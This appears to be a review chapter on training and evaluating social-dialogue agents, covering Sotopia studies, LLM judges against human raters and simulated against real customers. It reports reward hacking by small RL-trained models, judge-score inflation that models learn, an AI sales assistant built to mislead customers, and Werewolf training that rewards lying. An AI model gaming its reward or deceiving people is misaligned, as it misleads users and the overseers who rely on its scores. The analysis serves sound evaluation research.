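One way to repair scripts is to rewrite them so that private information comes out more gradually. In *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) had GPT-3.5 script conversations, such as those between a travel agent and a customer with particular tastes. The customers often revealed their tastes before the agent asked, so the researchers had the model revise the dialogues. This should help if the private information has come out by the time the scripted agent acts on it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) similarly finds that a learner can accurately imitate a better-informed expert when it can infer the hidden information from the history.

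Hong and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, a much smaller model, on the revised dialogues. This method favors actions that lead to success over those that are merely common in the data. Twelve people talked with this agent and with GPT-3.5, which was instructed to gather information. On the travel task, the participants rated the trained agent 4.0 out of 5 for asking useful questions, compared with 2.9 for GPT-3.5. With 50 simulated customers, however, the two agents had similar success rates, 86% and 82%. The simulated customers tended to say plainly what they liked, so the agents needed little skill to learn their preferences.

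Reinforcement learning also did better than plain imitation of the same dialogues, with satisfaction ratings of 3.4 versus 1.9 on the travel task. But for this comparison, participants read conversations that the researchers had prepared around difficult customers. The ratings for asking useful questions were almost the same, at 2.6 and 2.5. All the trained agents learned from revised dialogues, so the study can't show how much the revision helped.

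Developers could also filter out scripts that leak private knowledge, but a filter can miss a character who uses a hidden fact without mentioning it. *IdeaAnchor* (2026), which trains models to propose research ideas, used careful prompting to reduce open references to hidden material to 0–2% of outputs. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) searched for telltale words such as "secret" and "hint." Neither method would catch Donovan, who asks about Jacob without mentioning Benjamin's list.

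A better filter would check whether a model without the hidden information would have been likely to take the same action. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) uses a similar idea to train language-model agents, by keeping the informed teacher's actions close to those of an uninformed one. The learner can then copy what the teacher demonstrates, but the teacher can make less use of the hidden information.

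Weihs and colleagues keep the teacher unchanged but vary how much the student imitates it. Their method gives more weight to imitation where the student can predict the teacher's actions from its own observations, and more to rewards elsewhere. With scripts, a model could copy the phrasing and learn by trial and error how to find the friend. The method outperformed both pure imitation and pure reinforcement learning in grid worlds and simulated buildings, but these tests did not involve dialogue.

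The problem also affects a popular recent way of training models to reason. In on-policy self-distillation, a model attempts a math problem, and a copy of the model that has the solution scores the attempt word by word. Robert and Qader (2026) warn in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that if the copy has too much information, the model can memorize shortcuts that it won't be able to use later. Still, the model could in principle work out a math solution from the problem, whereas Donovan can't work out whom Benjamin knows just by thinking.

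### Generating each side separately

The most direct fix is to generate each side of the dialogue from only the information that speaker has. *Interactive Agents* (2024) did this for counseling, with one model playing the client and another the counselor. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), agents with private instructions negotiate turn by turn. If the learner receives the same private information as the agent it imitates, it no longer has to average over facts missing from its input.

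However, the learner may also copy the original agents' long-windedness and failed searches. Developers can keep only the successful dialogues, but this may make the data too agreeable again. Zhou and colleagues suggest helping the agents instead, for instance by having them keep a written record of what both sides have established or giving them limited access to what the partner is thinking.

Even without leaked information, generated dialogues can differ considerably from human ones. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several collections of counseling dialogues with 1,300 online chats between people seeking help and trained peer supporters. The help-seeker expressed a positive emotion at the end of 67.3% of the human chats, 60.8% of the researchers' own scripts, and 19.5% of their dialogues between separate agents. This fits a trade-off described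 in *Empath* (2026), in which a single writer has tighter control over the course of the conversation, while separate agents can respond to each other as it develops.

But the separate agents weren't very responsive either. Gong and colleagues measured how much the emotion in a counselor's turn helps predict the client's next emotional state, after controlling for the client's current state and the stage of the conversation. In all eight synthetic collections, which included both scripts and dialogues between separate agents, the link was significantly weaker than in the human chats. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because a language model labeled the emotions and all the human chats came from one dataset.

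More detailed prompts improved the overall course of GPT-4o's scripts but improved responsiveness only slightly. Clients first showed signs of recovery 38% of the way through instead of 26%, closer to the 56% in human chats. The link between the counselor's strategy and the client's next state rose from 0.007 to 0.013 bits, compared with 0.039 in human chats. Gong and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each closed less than 15% of the gap in responsiveness. The researchers worry that a model trained on such dialogues may learn when clients tend to feel better without learning which replies help them, though they didn't train a model to test this.

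## Human–AI and AI–AI episodes in Sotopia

Giving each agent only its own information makes a simulated conversation more realistic, but the partner is still a model. In the original Sotopia paper, Zhou and colleagues had a person play one of the two characters and left the rest of the simulation unchanged. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still sums up Sotopia with their finding that people did significantly better on the hardest tasks than GPT-4, the best model in the study. GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so the size of the gap matters less than how the researchers measured it.

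### People and GPT-4 on the hard tasks

The researchers built a chat interface in which people and models could take turns, and used it to run the 20 tasks of SOTOPIA-hard. They collected 20 episodes between two people and 40 between a person and GPT-4. The participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or a model.

Both GPT-4 and human raters scored the results. In each cell of this table, GPT-4's average comes first and the human raters' average second:

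| Dimension | GPT-4 with people | People with GPT-4 | People with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 4.85 / 5.25 | 5.95 / 6.53 | 6.15 / 6.05 |
| Believability | 9.25 / 8.48 | 9.15 / 8.53 | 9.10 / 8.43 |
| Knowledge | 2.80 / 1.53 | 2.95 / 1.55 | 2.65 / 2.00 |
| Secret | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −0.50 |
| Relationship | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.93 |
| Social rules | 0 / −0.38 | −0.60 / −0.70 | −0.10 / −0.45 |
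| Financial and material benefits | 0.50 / 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.45 / 0.33 |

GPT-4 differed significantly from people only in goal completion. The cleanest comparison is between GPT-4 paired with people and people paired with people, because only the agent changes while the tasks and the kind of partner stay the same. People lead by 1.30 points when GPT-4 is the judge, a significant difference, and by a non-significant 0.80 points according to human raters.

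Human raters scored people significantly higher than GPT-4 in the mixed episodes, 6.53 to 5.25. But the people were facing GPT-4 while GPT-4 was facing people, so their partners weren't equally difficult. People probably were better at these tasks, but the evidence is weaker than the usual one-line summary suggests. The raters' sample contained only 42 episodes with human participants, and the researchers had chosen the tasks because GPT-4 struggled with them, which favored people in the comparison.

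The same numbers give a rough idea of what GPT-4 was like as a partner. People scored 0.20 points lower with GPT-4 than with another person when GPT-4 rated the conversations, but 0.48 points higher when humans rated them. Zhou and colleagues don't report a significance test for either difference, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 was an easier or harder partner than a person.

### Opening at the target price

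GPT-4 and people differed more visibly in how they talked than in their scores. GPT-4 averaged 45.5 words per turn, and people averaged 16.8. Much of the difference arose because GPT-4 always rephrased what its partner had just said before answering, while people typically just answered. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback had made the model overly helpful. The rephrasing may also have helped some participants recognize GPT-4, even though nobody had told them what they were talking to.

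In one bargaining task, a seller offers a new Samsung phone for $650, with a private target of $610, and the buyer has a private target of $454. The instructions include a bonus for beating the target and a penalty for missing it badly. As the buyer, GPT-4 sometimes opened with a bid of $454, so further haggling could only push the price above its target. A human buyer first pointed out that the phone came without a store's warranty and might not be new, then offered $400. If each buyer met the seller halfway between $650 and the opening bid, GPT-4 would pay $552 and the human $525.

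In the human buyer's episode, the seller, apparently GPT-4, had just offered $620 and volunteered that this was slightly above its target price. From that, a buyer can tell how much room is left to negotiate.

GPT-4 also gave up on its goals sooner. When two characters had to agree on music, it tended to propose that each listen to a few chosen songs, while people held out for what they wanted. Despite these compromises, GPT-4's relationship scores were no better than those of people talking to each other.

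Habits like these could easily go unnoticed in AI–AI episodes. If both parties propose a compromise in the third turn, they agree quickly and a judge may score both decently. The weakness becomes apparent when a partner refuses to compromise. This is a plausible reason for an agent to do worse with people than with copies of itself, but the human study can't confirm it because it doesn't compare these episodes with GPT-4's conversations with itself on the same tasks.

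### The missing comparison

GPT-4 averaged 7.62 with AI partners and 4.85 with people, but some of that drop is due to the harder tasks used in the human episodes. Working out how much requires GPT-4's score with model partners on those same tasks. Zhou and colleagues chart the models' scores with one another on the hard tasks in an appendix, to show that the other models found them difficult too, but they don't compare those scores with the human episodes.

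The nearest published figure comes from a follow-up project that trained a small model on Sotopia-style conversations. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, reported that GPT-4 scored 5.89 on the 14 hard scenarios with GPT-3.5 as its partner and GPT-4 as the judge. That fills one of the two empty cells:

| GPT-4's partners | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 7.62 | 5.89 (GPT-3.5 only) |
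| People | not tested | 4.85 |

If the table is read across and then down, the harder tasks account for an estimated 1.73 points of the 2.77-point drop, or about 62%, and the human partners account for the other 1.04.

The estimate is rough. GPT-3.5 was a weaker partner than GPT-4, so GPT-4 might have scored differently with a copy of itself. The 5.89 may also not come from new episodes with GPT-3.5. *SOTOPIA-π* gives GPT-4's score on all tasks as 7.62, exactly the original paper's average over several partners, so its figures for GPT-4 may partly repeat earlier results. Nobody paired people with GPT-4 on the easier tasks, so we don't know how much a human partner would lower GPT-4's score there. The drop could be close to zero if both sides can easily get what they want.

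### When every partner is a model

A one-point effect of the partner would not be surprising, since swapping one model for another can change scores by that much. In the original experiments, weak partners such as Llama-2 lowered strong models' scores. Zhou and colleagues observed that these partners left questions unanswered and often lost track of their characters or failed to move the conversation forward. Most Sotopia scenarios are basically cooperative, so when one party contributes little, neither makes progress.

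With newer models, the effect can run in the opposite direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, paired GPT-5.5 with four partners, from a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters up to GPT-5.5 itself. These are GPT-5.5's own results for reaching its goals, as scored by a DeepSeek model:

| Partner | All Sotopia scenarios (0 to 10) | Hard scenarios (0 to 10) | *SOTOPIA-π* tasks (success rate) |
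|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.87 | 8.49 | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.88 | 8.77 | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 8.67 | 7.75 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.22 | 6.95 | 78.9% |

On the hard scenarios, which involve more conflict, GPT-5.5 scored more than one and a half points lower when its partner was another copy of itself instead of one of the two small models, probably because a capable partner defends its own goal. On the *SOTOPIA-π* tasks, however, a capable partner raised the success rate by up to 22 percentage points. This may be because those tasks are more cooperative, but the scoring also differs. The judge counts a success only if it can find a quote in which the partner clearly agrees, and a small model may go along politely without ever saying so.

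GPT-5.5 scored 6.95 when paired with itself, higher than the 6.15 that people scored with one another in 2023. But the two scores came from different judges, and no people took part in the newer episodes, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 now outperforms people on these tasks.

The choice of partner can even determine whether training appears to help or hurt. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train several small models for social conversation. Across all Sotopia scenarios, the score of their trained Qwen3-8B rose from 7.75 to 8.45 when the partner was Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 7.68 to 7.19 when the partner was GPT-5.5. The average over all four partners rose from 7.49 to 7.78, which hides this decline. People differ from all four models, so a higher average doesn't guarantee that a model will do better with people.

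Many researchers test an agent by pairing it with a copy of itself, and *SOTOPIA-Ω* (2025) treats the resulting score as an upper bound on the agent's social competence. GPT-5.5's results on the hard scenarios contradict this, since it did better with every other partner than with a copy of itself.

People can also be better partners for a model than a copy of itself. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) used a game in which two players must make matching proposals for dividing objects. In the cooperative version, GPT-3.5 scored an average of 0.7 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with people. The two copies rarely made matching proposals, whereas human partners guided the model, for instance by suggesting which objects to propose. In a partly competitive version, people had less reason to help, and the model scored 0.4 with a copy of itself and 0.8 with people.

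The effect of a human partner on an agent's score therefore depends on the agent and the task. People may help a weak agent succeed when both sides want the same thing, and exploit an overly accommodating one when their goals differ. SOTOPIA-hard brought out the tendency to exploit, while a benchmark full of cooperative tasks might have brought out the tendency to help.

### Forty episodes with the same friend

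Sotopia's episodes are independent of each other, but people usually deal with the same friends and colleagues repeatedly. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) puts the same two characters through about 40 episodes in a row. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 played the characters, and GPT-4 judged them. For a human baseline, a person played one character and a model played the other.

When the models received the full transcripts of all earlier episodes, their goal completion and believability declined as the chain grew longer, fastest for GPT-4o. They confused their own identity with their partner's and pursued goals from earlier scenarios. Replacing each transcript with a summary of 200 to 300 words largely solved the problem. Each summary covered what had happened, which negotiating tactics had worked and what the character had learned about its partner. GPT-4o and Gemini then scored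 nearly perfectly throughout the chain, as people did.

But most of the episodes didn't require any memory, because the researchers had generated the scenarios independently. Goel and Zhu therefore wrote five harder scenarios that built on earlier events, such as a second road trip with a friend who had been reluctant to drive on the first. With the summaries, the models' goal scores fell to between 6.6 and 6.9, while people scored as well as before. GPT-4o scored 5.9 without any memory, so the summaries raised its score by only one point.

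The human episodes show what the models were missing. One participant learned that a friend, a graphic designer, had a lot of drawings to finish. Many episodes later, the participant's character, also a designer, needed to borrow $3,000 from the same friend. The participant offered to help with the drawings for a share of the earnings and got $2,000. The friend usually offered $500 in this scenario.

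This is good evidence that the models of 2024 made poor use of a shared history, though the size of the gap between people and models is hard to judge. Goel and Zhu plot the human scores without giving averages, and they don't appear to say how many people played. People and models each played the same role, always opposite a model, so the comparison shows who plays that role better. It doesn't test transfer, because it can't show how GPT-4o would get on with a human friend over 40 conversations. A person might remind the model of what happened last time, or lose patience with it by the tenth episode.

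### Job offers and laptops with 290 people

In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simulation correctly predicts which features of an AI agent matter to people. They ran 2,000 simulated episodes on a Sotopia platform, with GPT-4o playing both the AI and the human user, and then had 290 paid participants take the user's part in the same scenarios.

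In two of the five scenarios, a job candidate negotiates salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the AI has a reason to mislead the user. In one of these, the AI is a sales assistant whose customer wants a cheap laptop and doesn't play games. The assistant knows the mid-range model would suit this customer perfectly, but its goal is to sell more expensive ones.

The researchers varied five traits of the AI: warmth, expertise, adaptability, attention to the user's state of mind, and transparency, which let the user sometimes read the AI's private reasoning. One version of the AI had all five set high, and each of the others lowered a single trait. The prompts also set the simulated users' extraversion and agreeableness to high or low.

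In the simulated job negotiations, the user's personality had the largest effects, while the AI's traits had little effect. Agreeable candidates were warmer but earned fewer points. With real people, the AI's traits, especially transparency, had the strongest effects in all five scenarios.

In the laptop scenario, an automatic judge gave lower scores for truthfulness, knowledge gained and financial benefit when a simulated customer could read the assistant's reasoning, but higher scores on all three when a human customer could. A developer deciding whether to show customers the reasoning would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two sets of episodes. The human participants, however, rated the assistant as less truthful when they could see its reasoning, possibly because the reasoning included its plan to sell them something more expensive.

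The finding about personality is weaker than it looks. The simulation had equal numbers of agreeable and disagreeable users, but only 25 of the 290 human participants counted as disagreeable. With so little variation, agreeableness was unlikely to show much effect, even if it matters a lot in real negotiations. Extraversion was more evenly spread among the participants, and it still had moderate effects.

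The groups were also small. Each scenario had 58 participants spread over five versions of the AI, or about 12 per version. Cohen and colleagues had calculated that 8 to 13 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of half a standard deviation. The usual formula for comparing two averages, with an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, gives

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63

people per group. Their method of estimating causes also doesn't provide significance tests for individual effects. The reversal in the laptop scenario could therefore be partly chance, and it needs repeating with several times as many customers before anyone relies on its size or direction.

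## Automatic judges versus human raters

Most of the scores quoted so far came from a language model that read finished transcripts. In the original Sotopia study, Zhou and colleagues checked how well GPT-4's scores matched people's. They sampled 222 episodes, 180 between two models and 42 with at least one human player, and had two crowd workers rate each one. Of 235 workers who took a qualifying test, 43 passed. The raters got the same instructions as GPT-4 and could see both characters' goals.

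The table shows the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the raters' average, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Dimension | Characters played by models | Characters played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
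| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secret | 0.22 | not available |

GPT-4's scores correlated best with human ratings on goal completion, which is one reason later researchers used that score for training. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a constant bias. If a judge's scores were always two points above the raters', the two would still correlate perfectly. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it more often scored too high than too low.

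Newer judges still make mistakes. In *SocialArena* (2026), individual human annotators matched the reference labels 84% of the time, and every automatic judge fell well short of that. *SocialGym* (2026) reports a better result for competitive games. When two players earned different rewards, a recent Qwen model gave the higher overall Sotopia score to the player with the higher reward 92.5% of the time, but the transcripts it read included how the game ended.

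### Near-perfect scores for secrets and rules

The secret and social rules scores are Sotopia's closest measures of dishonesty and rule-breaking, and they are among the scores on which GPT-4 agreed least with people. Both run from −10 to 0, and GPT-4 gave the four original models near-perfect averages, between −0.07 and −0.14. Human raters deducted more, especially for breaking social rules. They gave GPT-3.5 an average of −0.59 for social rules, compared with −0.08 from GPT-4. An appendix describes GPT-4 as "overly optimistic" on both dimensions.

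When violations are rare, an automatic judge can miss most of them and still look accurate. Suppose human raters deduct five points in each of 4 episodes out of 100. The judge deducts five points in one of those four and in one harmless episode. It agrees with the raters on 96 episodes, and both average scores are close to zero (−0.20 for the raters and −0.10 for the judge). But the judge has missed three of the four violations, and the correlation between its scores and theirs is only 0.34.

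When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of what each score range meant, the correlation for secrets fell to 0.03 and the one for social rules to −0.59. *Sentipolis* (2026), which compared newer judges with linguists, found good agreement overall but so few rule violations that the agreement figures for social rules were uninformative.

Neither of these two dimensions measures honesty, even if the judge scores them perfectly. The secret score rewards successful concealment. In one Sotopia episode, a prisoner trying to persuade another to confess begins by admitting that she covered up for her brother. Because this was her secret, the admission counts against her, and a convincing lie would have protected her score. The social rules dimension covers violations of moral rules or laws, which may or may not include lying. In *SocialGym*, almost every social rules score was 0 because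 deception within a game doesn't count as a violation.

A near-perfect score on either dimension is therefore weak evidence that an agent behaves honestly. A low score is more informative, since the judge tends to be lenient. To support a claim of honesty, researchers would have to compare what an agent says with the private information it was given. For example, they could tell the seller of the antique chair that one leg is cracked and have people count how often the seller denies it. They could also insert known lies into transcripts and measure how many the judge detects.

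### A small model trained on GPT-4's ratings

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4's goal scores to choose which dialogues to train a model on. They started with Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 write 100 new tasks, each for ten pairs of characters.

First, two copies of GPT-4 played out the tasks, and GPT-4 scored how well each character achieved its goal. The researchers kept the two best dialogues per task for each character, along with others that scored above a threshold. They trained Mistral to reproduce what the GPT-4 agents had said and done in these dialogues. Then copies of the trained Mistral played against each other, GPT-4 scored the results, and the researchers trained the model further on the top fifth of dialogues for each task.

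The researchers tested each model with GPT-3.5 as its partner across all 90 Sotopia scenarios. With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained model scored 7.62 for goal completion, up from 5.07 before training. GPT-4 also scored 7.62 as a participant.

Wang, Yu and colleagues then collected human ratings of 28 dialogues per model from the hard scenarios. Here GPT-4 and people scored the same dialogues:

| Model | GPT-4's score | Human score | GPT-4's excess | Correlation |
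|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Trained on its own best dialogues only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Trained on GPT-4's dialogues only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Trained on GPT-4's, then its own | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

When GPT-4 rated the dialogues, the fully trained model's score rose by 2.46 points, almost to GPT-4's own score. In human ratings, it rose by 1.40 points and remained nearly a point below GPT-4's. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings also fell to 0.58, which shows that GPT-4 had become worse at telling the trained model's good dialogues from its bad ones.

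Most of the extra inflation came from imitating GPT-4. One possible reason is that Mistral picked up GPT-4's manner more easily than its skill, and that manner raised the judge's scores. But the imitated dialogues had also been filtered. It's hard to say how much of the inflation is due to the filtering without a version trained on unfiltered dialogues.

The judge was also lenient about social rules. It found no violations by either of the partly trained models, while human raters gave them averages of −0.89 and −0.61.

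Human raters also scored the GPT-3.5 partner. When GPT-4 was the agent, it scored 5.25 and its partner 3.64. The fully trained Mistral scored 4.29 and its partner 5.55. Wang, Yu and colleagues think the partner's high score means the two sides reached agreement more often. It could also mean that the model gave away more than it got, as the agents trained on scripted bargaining may have done.

The human averages are imprecise because each model had only 28 dialogues. Neither the trained model's gap with GPT-4 (p = 0.21) nor its improvement over untrained Mistral (p = 0.06) was statistically significant. Some of the apparent tie with GPT-4 was also due to chance. On a larger set of 140 hard dialogues, GPT-4 as judge gave the trained model 5.34 and itself 5.92.

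### How selection favors the judge's mistakes

Some of this inflation is to be expected whenever developers select dialogues by an imperfect score. Suppose the score equals a dialogue's true quality plus an error. Quality is 4, 6 or 8, the error is −2, 0 or +2, and all nine combinations are equally common. The judge then gives these scores:

| True quality | Error of −2 | No error | Error of +2 |
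|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

On average, quality is 6 and the error is zero, so the judge looks unbiased. The three dialogues with the highest scores, 8, 8 and 10, have an average score of 8.67 but an average quality of only 7.33. The remaining 1.33 points are error. Keeping only these three dialogues improves the data, but only by half as much as the judge's scores suggest.

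In this example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71, the same as GPT-4's correlation with people on goal completion. More generally, if quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, error accounts for 1 − *r*² of the apparent improvement, where *r* is the correlation. That share is half at 0.71 and two-thirds at 0.58, the figure for the fully trained Mistral. These shares are probably too high for the real judge, because human raters' mistakes also lower the correlation.

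A model can learn a judge's errors if they depend on something in the text, but not if they are random. Suppose the judge adds two points whenever a character talks warmly about working together and subtracts two when a character is curt. A third of all the dialogues are warm, but two of the three selected for training are. A model trained on these will talk warmly more often. The same judge will then overrate the model's new dialogues, and no one can detect this from the judge's scores alone.

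### Rewards for each utterance

Instead of selecting whole dialogues, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, gave each utterance its own reward. They had GPT-4o play both characters and score the finished episode. GPT-4o then reread the conversation and rated how much each utterance had contributed to the result. The utterance's reward is

*r* = *G* × *A*,

where *G* is the episode's score and *A* is the contribution, between 0 and 1. If an episode scores 9 and an utterance gets a contribution of two-thirds, its reward is 6.

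The researchers did this separately for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, put the three rewards on a common scale and averaged them. They then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the reward of an utterance from the conversation up to that point. During reinforcement learning, the agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote 16 candidate replies at each point, and the reward model scored them.

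The trained agent did much better on the hard scenarios when GPT-4o could see the full conversation while rating each utterance. It scored 7.81, compared with 6.69 when GPT-4o couldn't see what came next. The lower score was no better than the 6.76 the agent had reached through imitation alone.

Yu and colleagues tested their agent with five judges and five partners, and conclude that it didn't engage in reward hacking, which means earning high rewards in ways the designers didn't intend. All five judges scored it above imitation, by between 0.86 and 1.49 points. This rules out a quirk of GPT-4o as the explanation, but all the judges were language models and may have similar biases. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), which also trained on Sotopia and averaged the scores of several judges, warns that averaging doesn't remove biases they all share.

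The improvement depended much more on the partner. These are the goal scores on the hard scenarios, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Partner | Imitation only | *SOTOPIA-RL* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained by imitation | 6.76 | 7.75 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.71 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 6.38 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 7.64 | 0.76 |

With Claude as the partner, the gain almost disappeared, and the average across all seven dimensions fell slightly. Yu and colleagues report the agent's score with GPT-4o as 7.39 in one place and 7.17 in another, so a difference of 0.2 points may not mean much.

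Four people on the research team's side also rated dialogues, 28 for each training method, without knowing which method had produced which character:

| Training method | GPT-4o's score | Human score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SOTOPIA-π* | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.67 |
| Reward for goal completion only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.75 |
| Rewards for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.87 |

The full method beat *SOTOPIA-π* by 0.97 points in GPT-4o's ratings and by 0.48 in human ratings. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards accounted for 0.60 of the 0.97 points, but only 0.09 of the 0.48. The comparison is approximate because GPT-4o's averages appear to come from the full set of hard dialogues, and Yu and colleagues don't report a significance test for the human scores. Still, the human ratings suggest that the agent did improve, by about half as much as GPT-4o's scores imply,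 and they give little support for adding the two rewards.

The correlation rose even as GPT-4o went from scoring 1.43 points above the human raters to scoring 1.92 points above them. A judge can become better at ranking an agent's dialogues while overrating all of them by more.

Length may be one of the things the judge overrates. The fully trained agent averaged 76.5 words per utterance, compared with 35.5 for *SOTOPIA-π* and 16.8 for the people in the original Sotopia study. Yu and colleagues present the longer utterances as evidence that the agent hadn't fallen back on short, formulaic replies. That is a reasonable check for that failure, but it doesn't show whether the agent had learned to say more than it needed to. Limiting the length of its replies and repeating the human ratings would help settle this.

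The agent also got worse at keeping secrets, which the reward didn't cover. Across all scenarios, its secret score fell from −0.09 to −0.61, and with other weightings of the three rewards it fell as low as −1.31. None of the three rewards had this effect alone. Automatic judges rarely deduct points for revealing secrets, so even a half-point drop deserves attention.

### One reward at the end

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have a single model play every participant and reward each participant when the conversation ends, rather than rating how much each utterance contributed. In their Sotopia experiments, GPT-5 scores both characters on all seven dimensions, and the combined score is the reward. The training algorithm first spreads the reward backward over the character's turns, giving earlier turns less credit, and then over the words within each turn.

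The researchers report reward hacking. If a conversation ends well, a poor turn in the middle can get credit for the result. Their small models repeated the instructions, mixed languages and produced other low-quality text that could still earn a reward. Training failed easily without countermeasures.

The researchers used three safeguards. They first trained the model to imitate good conversations, so that it started with reasonable behavior. During reinforcement learning, GPT-5 checked whether each turn was natural, showed some reasoning and avoided common faults, and a turn that failed got no reward of its own. Finally, the researchers stopped training when too many turns failed or the model's output became increasingly random. These safeguards deal with obvious nonsense, but they are less likely to catch a fluent reply that GPT-5 overrates, because GPT-5 both scores and filters the replies.

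Jiang and colleagues tested their agent in 100 conversations with the untrained Qwen model. It outscored an agent trained with *SOTOPIA-RL* in the same setup, and its lead was larger on new measures such as empathy and willingness to compromise. The judge was GPT-5-Chat, which is closely related to the model that supplied the rewards. The paper reports no human ratings and no results with other partners on Sotopia, so it is unclear whether the gains would hold with human raters or different partners. It also omits the secret scores because they were all near zero.

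One of the new measures, "strategic commitment," rewards promises that help a character reach its goal. In one example, one character wants fried chicken and the other is trying to eat healthily. The trained agent suggests fried chicken tonight and promises to go to a salad bar tomorrow. This may be a good compromise, but the episode ends before tomorrow, so the agent never has to keep its promise, whereas a real friend would find out the next day whether it did. Training an agent with a judge that rewards such promises could teach it to make them freely.

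Rewards based on a verifiable result don't solve the problem either. The researchers also trained a model on Werewolf, a game in which some players hide their identity while the others try to vote them out. The reward depended mainly on which side won, which can be determined without a judge. But one side always wins, however badly everyone plays, so poor turns could still earn a reward. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves who survived to the end had concealed their identity in 59% of cases, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. Lying well is part of playing this game well, so training a model to win also rewards it for lying.

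### Reading a conversation and taking part in one

The human raters in the *SOTOPIA-π* and *SOTOPIA-RL* studies read transcripts of conversations between models and never talked to the trained agents themselves. Their ratings therefore test the automatic judge's scores, but not how the agents perform with human partners. Even when human raters confirm an improvement, the agent may have achieved it by getting better at handling GPT-3.5 or another model that gives way easily. Yu and colleagues list direct tests with people as future work.

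*SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) does the opposite and has GPT-5.2 score people. Groups of three role-played five scenarios that required them to share some information and protect the rest. They averaged 0.84 out of 1 for managing information, compared with 0.62 for the best model. The paper takes this as evidence that the models' low scores reflect a real weakness rather than an overly strict judge. The human scores show that GPT-5.2 can give high marks, but not that it gives them to the right conversations, since nobody compared its scores with human ratings of the same episodes.

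A judge that works well on conversations between models may also be less reliable when people take part. In the original Sotopia study, GPT-4's ratings of believability and financial benefits matched human ratings less closely when people played the characters, though few of the rated episodes included people.

Raters and participants also notice different things. A rater who can see both characters' private information may spot a lie that the person being lied to would believe. A participant has to read and answer each 76-word message, and may give up on a conversation that looks successful to a rater. Asking participants how satisfied they were would reveal their frustration but could easily miss the lie. A study of whether an agent is both pleasant to deal with and honest needs people in both roles.

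## Simulated customers compared with real people

Judges disagree about how well a conversation went, so it helps to compare simulated and human partners on tasks where a program can check the result. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) created such customer service tasks for *τ-bench*, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with people on all 165 tasks.

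### A water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair

Each τ-bench task starts with instructions that only the customer sees. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or the exchange, Mei wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save. In the instructions, Mei is also in debt, sad and very brief.

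The agent sees the shop's policy and has software tools for looking up and changing orders. Under the policy, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. The agent therefore has to find out what Mei wants, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and process only the return. When the customer ends the conversation, a program computes the reward:

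*r* = *r*action × *r*output.

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information, which here are the two amounts. An agent that returns the bottle without mentioning $41.64 scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 play the customers. They tested each instruction with a GPT-4 agent and revised it until it seemed to allow only one outcome. An instruction that is clear to GPT-4 can still confuse a person, so this way of writing the tasks may favor simulated customers.

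### 451 people in the customer's place

The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were adults in the United States. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, producing 495 conversations with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. Four of the models were trained specifically to imitate users or to sound human, and the rest were general-purpose.

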